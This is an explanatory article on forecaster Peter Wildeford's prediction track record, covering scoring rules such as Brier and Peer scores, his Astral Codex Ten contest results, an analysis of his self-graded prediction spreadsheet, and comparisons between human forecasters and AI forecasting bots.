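# Peter Wildeford's forecasting practice and public prediction track record

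## Peter Wildeford's career and how forecasts are scored

Peter Wildeford is an American forecaster and AI policy researcher who writes the newsletter The Power Law. Forecasting here means stating a probability for a defined event before anyone knows the outcome, such as a 70% chance that a named bill becomes law by December 31. Wildeford forecasts on the site Metaculus and in the yearly prediction contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten (the ACX contest). He placed first among 2,975 entrants in the 2025 ACX contest.

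In the 2022 Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Forecasting the things that matter*, Wildeford argued that people deciding whom to trust should look mainly at past predictions, and much less at a Harvard degree or a slot on CNN. Judging Wildeford by that standard takes some care, since a record can look good because the forecaster is skilled or because the questions were easy and the grader was lenient.

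### Career

Wildeford first worked as a data scientist for about five years, at DataRobot, Avant, Clearcover and other companies. In 2018 Wildeford and Marcus A. Davis founded Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works on animal welfare, global health and AI policy, and ran it as co-CEOs. Rethink Priorities (2024) announced on July 17, 2024 that Davis had become sole CEO and that Wildeford would stay on to work on AI. Wildeford published earlier writing under the name Peter Hurford, which is still in the address of Wildeford's account on the discussion site LessWrong.

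Wildeford also co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that Rethink Priorities sponsored, and was its Chief Advisory Executive by the 2024 announcement. Wildeford's title changed to Chief Strategy Officer in 2025, when the institute appointed a new executive director, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*.

By mid-2026 Wildeford was head of policy at the AI Policy Network. On a mentor page for MATS, an AI safety training program, Wildeford describes the network's work as "advocacy around AI safety, especially in DC". The AI Policy Institute, which has the same founder, calls the network "an advocacy and lobbying non-profit". Wildeford now both forecasts AI and campaigns on AI policy, which makes scores kept by other people more useful, though it doesn't make the forecasts worse.

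The newsletter dates from early 2025. In *Peter Wildeford's Shortform*, Wildeford promised readers "forecast-driven analysis about AI, national security, innovation, and emerging technology". Reletter's directory entry, *The Power Law*, lists two other authors, IAPS researchers Oscar Delaney and Erich Grunewald, so a prediction in the newsletter may not be Wildeford's own.

### From question to ruling

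Metaculus combines its users' probability forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. A prediction market uses prices instead. A share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. Wildeford told Clearer Thinking that some prices for the 2024 elections on PredictIt, a prediction market, looked skewed but were not worth betting on, given the fees and the long wait for a payout. This shows an interest in markets but does not establish a trading record. In the same interview, Wildeford said a weakness of Metaculus is that users who get something badly wrong can quietly disappear, whereas a bettor would have lost money.

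The ACX contest gives all entrants the same questions. Sam Marks and Eric Neyman ran the 2022 edition for the blog's author, Scott Alexander. They limited entrants to five minutes of research per question and barred them from looking at prediction markets. Metaculus has hosted the contest since 2024.

Any logged-in Metaculus user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the proposals. Questions usually take the form "Will X happen by date Y?", with some background, resolution criteria and often fine print for unusual cases. A question opens for forecasts and closes on a stated date. Only Metaculus administrators can then resolve it, by ruling on whether the event happened under those criteria. A yes-or-no question normally resolves Yes or No. It resolves Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and administrators annul it if the facts are clear but one of the question's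 assumptions did not hold. Ambiguous and annulled questions do not count toward anyone's score. One 2025 question, about an AI and a Starbucks order, was annulled, which disappointed a commenter on Astral Codex Ten.

Metaculus likens a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract, and forecasters have to read them that way. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about a North Korean missile launch. The launch took place, but the question resolved No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Forecasters who judged North Korea correctly but skimmed the rules scored badly.

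Rulings on individual questions can also change the rankings. After the 2022 ACX contest, a participant pointed out flaws in how questions had been resolved. For instance, the organizers had ruled that no Cabinet-level official resigned from the Biden administration, but Eric Lander, a science adviser who technically held that rank, had resigned. Astral Codex Ten reports that the corrections changed third through fifth place but not first or second, and moved a few very confident entrants by a few dozen places in a field of 508.

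### Scoring a 70% forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The score for a set of questions is the average of their individual scores.

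Saying 70% thus risks a worse score than saying 50%, and the risk pays off only if the 70% is about right. If such events really do happen seven times in ten, the forecaster gets 0.09 seven times and 0.49 three times, which averages 0.21. Someone who says 90% about the same events gets 0.01 seven times and 0.81 three times. That averages 0.25, no better than a shrug. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected Brier score is

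*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term reflects how unpredictable the event is, which no forecaster can change. The second is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when an honest forecast gives the best expected score. Some plausible rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers one that awards the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone who knows that a fair die shows a six about 17% of the time would average 0.72 by saying so, and 0.80 by claiming 5%.

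The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the 70% forecast, that is −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not, compared with −0.69 for a 50% forecast. A perfect score is zero. The log and Brier scores differ mostly at the extremes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who says 99.9% and is wrong gets 0.998. These barely differ because the Brier score cannot go above 1, but the corresponding log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Claiming 100% and being wrong would score minus infinity, and Metaculus only accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

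Metaculus derives two further scores from the log score. The Baseline score measures accuracy relative to chance. For a yes-or-no question it is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is now the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores +100. The Peer score measures accuracy relative to other forecasters. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. The same 70% forecast can therefore get very different Peer scores depending on what others predicted.

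| Score | 70%, event happens | 70%, event does not happen | 50%, happens / does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Log | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.69 / −0.69 |
| Baseline | +48 | −74 | 0 / 0 |
| Peer, if everyone else said 50% | +34 | −51 | 0 / 0 |
| Peer, if everyone else said 90% | −25 | +110 | −59 / +161 |

In the last row, the forecaster thought the event was likely, and it happened, but they still lost points because the other forecasters gave it a higher probability. Peer scores on each question add up to zero across all forecasters, so nobody can accumulate points on questions that everyone finds easy.

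Actual Metaculus scores also depend on time. A forecast stands until its author changes it, and the site averages the score over the question's whole scheduled life, with zero for any stretch before the first forecast. Under the tournament rules that Metaculus adopted in March 2024, an entrant's rank depends on the sum of their Peer scores, and a skipped question adds zero. A high rank thus reflects early and wide participation as well as accuracy. (A "spot" score drops the averaging and uses only the forecast standing at one set moment.)

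On the site's general leaderboards, Baseline Accuracy is a sum across questions, which favors people who answer many. Peer Accuracy is an average, but Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* explains that anyone whose forecasts cover the equivalent of fewer than 30 full questions still has their total divided by 30, so that one lucky guess is unlikely to win a medal. Both leaderboards date from late 2023. When Wildeford mentioned ranking 40th on Metaculus in the Clearer Thinking interview, the site's main score was still an older points system that combined elements of both, so that rank is not quite comparable with a later one.

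A proper score rewards honest forecasts on average, but honest forecasts may not give the best chance of coming first. Ryan Kupyn, who won the 2022 ACX contest, told Astral Codex Ten that the strategy was to aim for a high-variance result, since last place was no worse than second. Kupyn thought other entrants underrated the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine. On questions an invasion would affect, such as inflation and asset prices, Kupyn therefore gave higher probabilities than seemed right in isolation. A single first place is thus weaker evidence of skill than a run of high finishes, even when the scoring is sound.

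### Calibration, discrimination and grading oneself

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Marks pointed out that this is easy to achieve. Someone who picks a random team in every basketball game of the year and gives it a 50% chance of winning will be almost perfectly calibrated, because about half the picks will win. But the forecasts are useless because they lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Marks calls this "informativeness".

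Here are three invented forecasters who answer the same 100 questions, 50 of which turn out Yes:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% on all 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.250 | −0.69 |
| Ben | 90% on 50, 10% on the other 50 | 45 of 50, 5 of 50 | 0.090 | −0.33 |
| Cleo | 99% on Ben's first 50, 1% on the rest | 45 of 50, 5 of 50 | 0.098 | −0.47 |

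Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts are useful for making decisions. Cleo separates likely events from unlikely ones exactly as well as Ben but is overconfident, since the events Cleo put at 99% happened 90% of the time. This leaves Cleo's Brier score close to Ben's but makes the log score much worse.

Ana, Ben and Cleo faced the same questions, but people who grade themselves usually choose their own. Under the formula above, a perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect a Brier score of about 0.05 on events with a 95% chance and 0.24 on events with a 60% chance, so two equally skilled people could publish averages that differ by a factor of five. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, raised the problem of unequal difficulty with Wildeford in the 2022 interview. Metaculus addresses it with the Peer score, but that requires many people to answer the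 same question, which usually doesn't happen with a prediction in a newsletter.

Luck also affects the score. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten independent predictions at 70%, five or fewer will come true about 15% of the time, and nine or ten will come true about 15% of the time. Five hits give a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than saying 50% throughout, while nine give 0.13, which looks excellent. With 100 such predictions, the number of hits lands between 61 and 79 about 95% of the time, so the score is much more informative. These figures assume that the events are unrelated, which they often aren't. As Kupyn's strategy illustrates, one invasion can settle several related questions at once, so a list of 40 predictions may contain far fewer than 40 independent tests.

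People who grade their own forecasts also decide whether the predicted events happened. The commentator Matt Yglesias marked a prediction that Nancy Pelosi would announce plans to retire as true, although she had only said she would step down as Democratic leader. Vox's Future Perfect team rated itself "partially right" for predicting that the Biden administration would set a social cost of carbon above $100, when the administration had only talked about doing so. Both predictions were false as written, and the mistakes came to light only because the 2022 ACX contest reused the questions. I doubt either grader meant to cheat, because it is easy to grade what one meant instead of what one wrote.

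A forecaster's score also depends on when it is calculated. The *Medals FAQ* gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise certain to resolve No after five years. If five resolve Yes this week, a forecaster who said 99% on all ten will look perfect next week, with five right out of five, but very bad in five years, with five right out of ten. To prevent this, Metaculus assigns each question to the period in which it was due to close, even if it resolves early. For a self-published scorecard, the nearest substitute is to count the predictions that are still open.

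## Results in contests scored by others

Wildeford's ranks in the ACX contest are public for 2022, 2023 and 2025. These ranks avoid the main problems with a self-graded record, but they don't show how close the scores were, and the rules changed from year to year.

### The ACX contests from 2022 to 2025

The 2022 contest had 508 entrants and 71 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Dow would end the year above 35,000. Marks and Neyman used a version of the log score in which lower totals were better. According to Astral Codex Ten, perfect foresight would have scored 0 and answering 50% to every question would have scored 40.2. Kupyn won with 25.7, about a third lower than the score for answering 50% throughout. Wildeford came 20th, ahead of 96% of the field, though 11% of entrants would have done better by answering 50% every time.

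Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) explains that Alexander split the 2023 contest into two modes. In "Blind Mode", entrants spent at most five minutes on each of 50 questions and could not see one another's guesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Stage 2 Of Prediction Contest* reports 3,295 entrants. Alexander then released all the guesses and invited people to submit improved forecasts by any method, including research, prediction markets and algorithms. About 460 people entered this "Full Mode". Wildeford came 65th in Blind Mode and 12th in Full Mode. The median scores were almost identical, so the extra time and information seem to have helped the typical Full Mode entrant little.

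Alexander later found that the scoring criteria were ambiguous. Under the other reading, Wildeford was 2nd in Full Mode, behind Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320*. Alexander did not say what the ambiguity was, but it may have concerned skipped questions, because the best scorer among people who had answered all fifty moved from 8th to 1st in Blind Mode. The same forecasts placed 12th under one formula and 2nd under another, so small differences in rank don't mean much.

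Metaculus took over the contest in 2024. It ranked entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, using the forecasts that stood on January 21, and hid the Community Prediction until February so that nobody could copy it. Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) lists 42 questions. When the next contest opened, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2025) that Metaculus had asked to delay the 2024 results because of "complications". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 369* (2025) later attributed the delay to a recalculation of some scores. It named only the three winners who had answered Alexander's email, and Wildeford was not among them. Metaculus also warned that the leaderboard on the contest page was not the actual ranking, so Wildeford's 2024 placing appears unpublished.

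The 2025 contest had 36 questions, with forecasts due by January 31, according to Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025). The questions covered Argentina's poverty rate, whether Elon Musk would stop advising Donald Trump and face Trump's public criticism, and whether any rationalist, effective altruist or AI safety researcher would appear on Joe Rogan's podcast, among other topics. Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) that Wildeford placed first of 2,975, but did not give his score, so the margin of victory is unknown. An entrant's review, Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, gives the field as 4,557. The larger number may include people who started forecasting after the deadline, but neither source explains the difference.

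The prizes also changed, which affects how to interpret the win. In 2024, first place earned $1,000 of a $2,500 pool, which rewarded the kind of gambling that Kupyn described. In 2025, the pool was $10,000, but Alexander says the top finishers got about $100 each. Entrants therefore had little financial reason to gamble on coming first, though winning still brought prestige.

| Contest | Questions | Entrants | Wildeford's rank | Top share of field |
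|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71 | 508 | 20th | 3.9% |
| 2023, Blind Mode | 50 | 3,295 | 65th | 2.0% |
| 2023, Full Mode | 50 | about 460 | 12th (2nd under the other formula) | 2.6% (0.4%) |
| 2024 | 42 | 2,087 by Entropic Thoughts' count | unpublished | unknown |
| 2025 | 36 | 2,975 | 1st | 0.03% |

### Luck and skill

Suppose that all entrants were equally good and chance alone decided the order. The probability of finishing at least as high as Wildeford did in 2022, in Blind Mode in 2023 and in 2025 would then be

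20/508 × 65/3,295 × 1/2,975 ≈ 1 in 3.8 million

(Full Mode doesn't count as a separate trial here, because it reused the Blind Mode questions.)

This number overstates how unlikely such a record is by chance, because it is the chance of matching those three ranks in those particular years. A win in 2022 followed by two good results would have looked just as impressive. The chance that three random ranks have a product this small is about 1 in 29,000.

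The odds also depend on which years are counted. If Wildeford finished in the exact middle of the field in 2024, adding that result would bring the odds to about 1 in 9,500. People are examining this record partly because Wildeford won in 2025, and someone had to win that contest. The 2022 and 2023 results alone come to about 1 in 160 by the same method. Among a few hundred people who entered both contests, one or two might do that well by chance.

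Luck alone is still a very poor explanation of Wildeford's whole record. But rejecting that explanation shows only that he is better than the typical entrant, who is not very good. In 2023, someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored slightly better than someone who got the average score on each question.

The contest gives a rough measure of how much a high rank depends on skill. Of the 15 top scorers in 2022, five entered again in 2023 and averaged the 88th percentile, or about 395th place, according to Astral Codex Ten. They should have finished near the top again if their first success had been all skill. If it had been all luck, their expected average would have been around the 50th percentile, with only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of averaging the 88th or higher. Alexander concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and owe the rest of their rank to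 luck. With only five people, though, one bad result could lower the average a lot. Wildeford placed 20th in 2022, so he was not in that group, but he reached the 98th percentile in Blind Mode in 2023. That result is better evidence of skill than his 2022 rank because it came from a new set of questions and a much larger field.

Coming first takes luck even for a very good forecaster. If the 2025 winner was bound to come from the best 5% of entrants, about 150 people, and all of them were equally skilled, each would have had a 1 in 150 chance. Winning would then show that Wildeford belonged to this group, but not that Wildeford was better than the other 149. Skill levels do differ, so the win is some evidence that Wildeford was near the top of such a group, but much weaker evidence than "first of 2,975" suggests. The 2023 Blind Mode winner, a data analyst, reported no formal forecasting experience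 beyond some slightly unprofitable bets in 2016. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 323*, the winner described going with gut feeling and skipping some questions.

Related questions also reduce the number of independent tests of a forecaster's skill. The 2025 questions covered Musk's relationship with Trump, the release of Epstein documents and the number of deportations, so one good judgment about how the administration would behave could have improved several answers. Results from different years may not be fully independent either. Skerry, a 2022 prizewinner, credited a habit of giving "business as usual" more weight than most people do. A habit like that can help a forecaster for several quiet years in a row and then fail badly.

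### Individuals against aggregates

A forecaster can be much better than most people and still be less accurate than a combination of many people's forecasts. Alexander's results for the first two contests allow a comparison:

| Forecast | Percentile in 2022 | Percentile in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of the superforecasters | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
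| Prediction markets | 99.5th | 89th (Manifold only) |
| Metaculus | not included | 99.5th |
| Wildeford, five minutes a question | 96th | 98th |

Wildeford easily beat the typical superforecaster in both 2022 and 2023. In 2022 he was about level with the average of 12 superforecasters and behind the markets. In 2023 he was behind Metaculus, whose entry weighted its users' forecasts by their past accuracy.

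These comparisons favor the aggregates somewhat, because people forecasting on Metaculus or betting in a market could do as much research as they liked. Full Mode entrants could also research freely, and under the original scoring Wildeford still finished at about the 97th percentile of entrants. Under the alternative scoring, Wildeford's rank of 2nd out of 460 is above the 99th percentile, so it's unclear from the record whether Wildeford outperformed Metaculus that year.

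The accuracy of aggregate forecasts also varies from year to year. The 2022 market prices came mostly from tiny markets on Manifold, a play-money site, and beat 506 of 508 entrants. A year later, Manifold had around 150 traders per question and did worse than a simple average of everyone's guesses. Metaculus' 99.5th-percentile finish is also a single year's result, though it fits with other findings that combining good forecasters' predictions works well.

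Alexander thought that most people who beat Metaculus in a given year do so by luck and will fall back the next. He thought a few might be able to do it consistently, and his leading candidate was Karger, who placed 7th in 2022 and 5th in 2023. Wildeford became a more plausible candidate by winning in 2025. Entropic Thoughts calculates a Brier score of 0.17 for the 2025 community forecast on the 32 yes-or-no questions that resolved, against 0.21 for the review's author, who placed 218th. Without Wildeford's score on the same questions, it is unclear how much his winning entry improved on the community forecast.

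A Metaculus forecast with many participants is a reasonable default for someone who only wants a probability, even when Wildeford has also given one. Wildeford's skill is more useful on questions that no crowd has answered.

### Where the ranking labels come from

Short biographies and headlines give Wildeford various rankings. To check one, a reader needs to know the leaderboard, the period and the scoring rule. Metaculus has many leaderboards covering different periods and question lengths, and the current ones can change daily, according to Metaculus' *Leaderboards*. Metaculus awards medals based on these rankings and uses them to help choose its paid "Pro Forecasters".

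The label "Top 50 forecaster on Metaculus" is the easiest to trace. It appeared in the notes to the October 2022 Clearer Thinking interview. Wildeford said in the interview that he ranked 40th on an all-time list under the old points system, which is consistent with the label. The label was already dated when the notes appeared, because Greenberg had recorded the conversation in late 2021.

Alexander wrote in 2026 that Wildeford "regularly makes the top 20 or so", referring to the ACX contest. This matches 20th place in 2022 and either Full Mode rank in 2023, but not 65th place in Blind Mode. MATS calls Wildeford "a top-20 forecaster on Metaculus" without giving a period or scoring rule, so it could mean a yearly ranking, an all-time ranking or a single tournament.

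On September 9, 2025, the prediction market Polymarket ran an interview in its newsletter, *The Oracle*, under a headline that called Wildeford "#3 Top Forecaster". The newsletter's listing doesn't name a leaderboard. The headline can't refer to the 2025 ACX result, which came out months later, and it doesn't establish a rank among Polymarket's traders.

Two grander labels, "top 1% every year since 2022" and "world champion forecaster", have no traceable source. The first is false if it refers to the ACX contest, where Wildeford was in the top 4% in 2022 and the top 2% in Blind Mode in 2023. It might be true of some yearly Metaculus leaderboard. The Clearer Thinking notes list top 1% results for Wildeford in five Kaggle competitions, but those are data science contests, where entrants build statistical models. Forecasting has no recognized world championship. People who use the second label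 may be thinking of the ACX win, and "winner of the 2025 ACX contest" is more modest and easy to check.

### Wildeford and the AI forecasters

Alexander invited bots into the 2025 contest. Among them, GreeneiBot2 came 9th, and metac-o1+asknews, a Metaculus bot that combined OpenAI's o1 model with a news search service, came 11th. Wildeford beat both, but the contest compared Wildeford only with AI from January 2025, when all the forecasts were made. In an interview for Center for AI Policy's *Peter Wildeford on AI Policy*, Wildeford said that AI was probably better at forecasting than a typical person, because most people have little experience of forecasting.

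Large fields can make a rank look better than it is. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, one of Metaculus' bots ranked 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 participants had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Many of the 2,975 people in the ACX contest may also have been casual participants, in which case Wildeford had far fewer serious competitors than the size of the field suggests.

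Metaculus has run more careful comparisons of bots with its Pro Forecasters, who must have scores in the top 2% of all users, according to FAS's *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. In the first months of 2026, ten Pros and the leading bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus took the median of each team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions and computed a head-to-head score, on which zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

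The Pros still won narrowly, but the difference could be chance. They did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger. Individual Pros kept a clearer lead, with nine of the ten outscoring every bot. The best bot was again GreeneiBot2. The bots did slightly worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions, the main format of the ACX contest, and slightly better on numerical ones, though these samples were small.

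By the summer the evidence for parity was stronger. In July 2026 FRI announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its benchmark for comparing the two. In August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, but now thinks they are close. He cautions that open tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

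In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander describes two possible futures for AI forecasting. If the best humans are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, AI will level off at or slightly above them. Otherwise it will keep improving until it is far ahead. In the first case, a record like Wildeford's would remain close to the best available, though cheap software could match it. In the second, the fact that he beat 2,974 entrants in 2025 would be of little help in deciding whether to prefer his forecasts to a machine's.

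The 2026 contest should provide a more current comparison, but its ranking isn't due until early 2027 because most of the questions can't resolve until the year ends. The contest allows bots, and Metaculus froze the forecasts on January 17, 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026).

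## Public predictions and how they turned out

The fullest record of Wildeford's forecasting outside contests is a public spreadsheet that begins two days after the 2020 US presidential election. Each row has a date, a prediction, a probability, the outcome and a Brier score. Wildeford chose the questions and judged the outcomes. More recent forecasts appear in social media posts and in The Power Law, often without a probability.

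### The spreadsheet, 2020–2021

The first 99 predictions date from November 5, 2020 to February 5, 2021, and all of them have resolved. Fifty-six concern Donald Trump, mostly his last weeks in office and his second impeachment, and another ten concern the price of Bitcoin. These six give an idea of the range:

| Date | Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 5, 2020 | Democrats control the Senate at least once by 2042 | 97% | Yes | 0.001 |
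| Jan 6, 2021 | Trump completes his term | 95% | Yes | 0.003 |
| Jan 7, 2021 | Bitcoin reaches $100,000 by the end of 2024 | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Jan 8, 2021 | Twitter bans Trump before January 20 | 5% | Yes | 0.903 |
| Jan 14, 2021 | Trump becomes president in the 2024 election | 2% | Yes | 0.960 |
| Jan 28, 2021 | California voters recall Governor Newsom by the end of the year | 3% | No | 0.001 |

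Metaforecast, a free tool for searching forecasts from more than ten platforms, at one time imported the spreadsheet. *Introducing Metaforecast* (2021) explains that the tool was meant to gather forecasts scattered across sites such as Metaculus and PredictIt. Wildeford's inclusion was unusual for an individual, but it is not evidence of accuracy. The import copied only the latest version of each open prediction, so Metaforecast's users did not see how earlier predictions had turned out. Every prediction from Wildeford got the same three-star quality rating, which was fixed in the code.

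The 99 predictions have an average Brier score of 0.178 and an average log score of −0.54. Answering 50% every time would have given 0.25 and −0.69. Forty of the 99 events happened, so a forecaster who knew that total in advance and answered 40% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.24. Wildeford did better than that, which required giving higher probabilities, on average, to the events that happened than to those that didn't.

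It's hard to say how good 0.178 is, though, because nobody else answered the same questions. The reviewer at Entropic Thoughts got 0.12 in one 2025 contest and placed 39th of 2,983, but 0.23 was enough for 17th of 378 in a late-2024 contest with harder questions.

Wildeford's worst mistake by Brier score was about Trump's political future. On January 14, 2021, eight days after the attack on the Capitol, Wildeford gave Trump a 15% chance of being on the 2024 Republican primary ballot, a 7% chance of winning the nomination and a 2% chance of winning the presidency. All three happened. These forecasts account for a seventh of the total Brier penalty, and the average score would be 0.157 without them, though they are in effect one misjudgment counted three times. Wildeford left them in the spreadsheet and marked them wrong more than three years later.

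### Calibration

Wildeford does not appear to have published a calibration table for these predictions, but the rows are enough to make one:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Average forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 32 | 5% | 4 (13%) |
| 12–30% | 24 | 21% | 6 (25%) |
| 31–50% | 11 | 43% | 7 (64%) |
| 55–70% | 16 | 63% | 11 (69%) |
| 71–90% | 11 | 81% | 7 (64%) |
| 95–99% | 5 | 96% | 5 (100%) |

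Events that Wildeford considered likely happened more often than those he considered unlikely, but his forecasts look somewhat overconfident. Events he put at 10% or less happened more than twice as often as predicted, and those at 71–90% happened less often than predicted. His Brier score was 0.178, whereas the expected score would have been 0.136 if every stated probability had been right. A few surprises about Trump could have produced much of this gap, because the events were far from independent. If all 99 had been independent, the gap would be a little over two standard deviations, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

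These predictions cover only three months, from November 2020 to February 2021, and predate all of the contest results, so they are a poor guide to Wildeford's current calibration.

### Problems with the spreadsheet's scores

Splitting one question into many can make a Brier score look better. On January 14, 2021, Wildeford divided the number of Republican senators who would vote to convict Trump into eight ranges. Seven senators did, and Wildeford had given the 7–8 range 31%, more than any other. His Brier score averaged 0.074 across the eight ranges. But someone who knew nothing and gave each range an equal 12.5% would also have scored well, averaging 0.109, because seven of the eight ranges were bound to be wrong and a low probability on each earns a good score.

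Wildeford tried again on January 26 with five ranges for the total vote. He gave a 71% chance to 53–56 votes and 8% to 57–63. The Senate voted 57 to 43. His average Brier score across the five ranges was 0.274, worse than the 0.16 he would have scored by giving each range 20%. This was a bad forecast, though his overall average doesn't show it.

The spreadsheet also counts each update as a new prediction. Wildeford raised his estimate of the chance of a second impeachment from 30% to 60% and then 80% within a week, and all three forecasts count equally. Metaculus would weight each by how long it stood. Updating is good practice, but with equal weighting a forecaster could improve their average score by adding easy updates shortly before an event.

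On January 8, 2021, Wildeford gave Twitter a 5% chance of banning Trump before January 20, 15% on January 20, 50% later in the year and 40% not at all in 2021. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, but their probabilities sum to 110%. Twitter banned Trump on January 8, and Wildeford wrote next to the 5% forecast, "Wow! I guess I was overconfident here".

Wildeford marked at least one of his predictions incorrectly. He gave a 95% chance that historians in C-SPAN's next survey would rank Trump among the three worst presidents, and marked this as right. The 2021 survey ranked Trump 41st of 44, above only Franklin Pierce, Andrew Johnson and James Buchanan. Correcting this error raises the average Brier score from 0.178 to 0.187.

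Another doubtful ruling went against Wildeford, who had given a 30% chance that a new COVID variant would require an update to existing vaccines by the end of 2021. Wildeford marked this as having happened in February, but US regulators did not authorize an updated vaccine until August 2022. "Requires" is vague enough that either answer is defensible, but a No would have lowered the average to 0.174. Wildeford's errors therefore don't look self-serving. An outside grader would still probably have caught the first error and asked for clearer wording on the second prediction.

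A separate column labels each prediction right or wrong based on which side of 50% it fell, giving 71 right, 24 wrong and four at exactly 50%. This column is best ignored. For example, Wildeford split the 2022 Ohio Senate race into six options and gave the highest probability, 40%, to a Republican outside three named candidates, which the column marks "Wrong" even though such a candidate won.

In ten of the notes, Wildeford compared a forecast with conventional wisdom, and he claimed to have beaten it seven times. Three of those seven were versions of the same forecast, that Trump would serve out the last two weeks of his term. Wildeford didn't record what probability conventional wisdom gave, so readers can't check the claims or calculate anything like a Peer score.

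Wildeford used the same format to score predictions by the cartoonist and political commentator Scott Adams. The 25 scored predictions average 0.31, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Wildeford found them through Twitter and Google searches, so the sample could be unrepresentative. He concedes in a note that Adams might dispute a ruling about a coup after the 2020 election.

Wildeford does not appear to have published a yearly list of self-scored predictions since then. The issues of his newsletter that Reletter lists from around the turn of 2026 include a template for a quarterly review but no forecasting scorecard. His public scores for 2022, 2023 and 2025 are his contest ranks.

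### Claude 4.5's time horizon

On October 7, 2025, Wildeford (2025) predicted on the social network Bluesky that METR would put Claude 4.5's time horizon at between two and four hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. The usual figure is for a 50% success rate on software tasks. Wildeford was arguing against the view that the release of GPT-5 had shown that progress from scaling was over, and he offered the new Claude as a test of whether earlier trends were holding.

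The only Claude 4.5 model at the time was Sonnet 4.5. As the forum user tdko noted, METR's first estimate for it was 1 hour 53 minutes, seven minutes below Wildeford's range. METR (2026) later gave 122 minutes in a table from January, and 164 minutes for the same tasks run on new evaluation software. By then, Anthropic had also released a stronger model, Opus 4.5.

| Model and measurement | Time horizon | 95% interval | Within 2–4 hours? |
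|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, first estimate | 113 min | | No, 7 minutes short |
| Sonnet 4.5, January 2026 table | 122 min | 59–252 min | Yes, by 2 minutes |
| Sonnet 4.5, new software | 164 min | 71–437 min | Yes |
| Opus 4.5, original tasks | 289 min | 110–1,268 min | No, too high |
| Opus 4.5, expanded tasks | 320 min | 170–729 min | No, too high |

It is probably fairest to call the prediction a narrow miss, because it most naturally refers to METR's first figure for the model that existed. A Metaculus question would have avoided the ambiguity by naming the model and the publication that counted.

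The miss is weak evidence about Wildeford's judgment, though. The interval around the January figure contains the whole range from two to four hours, so the measurement can't really distinguish a hit from a miss. Wildeford missed by 6%, and in another note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) argues that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

A correct forecast wouldn't have been very impressive either. GPT-5 already had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so anyone who assumed the new Claude would roughly match it would have predicted a value in the range. Wildeford also gave no probability, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score.

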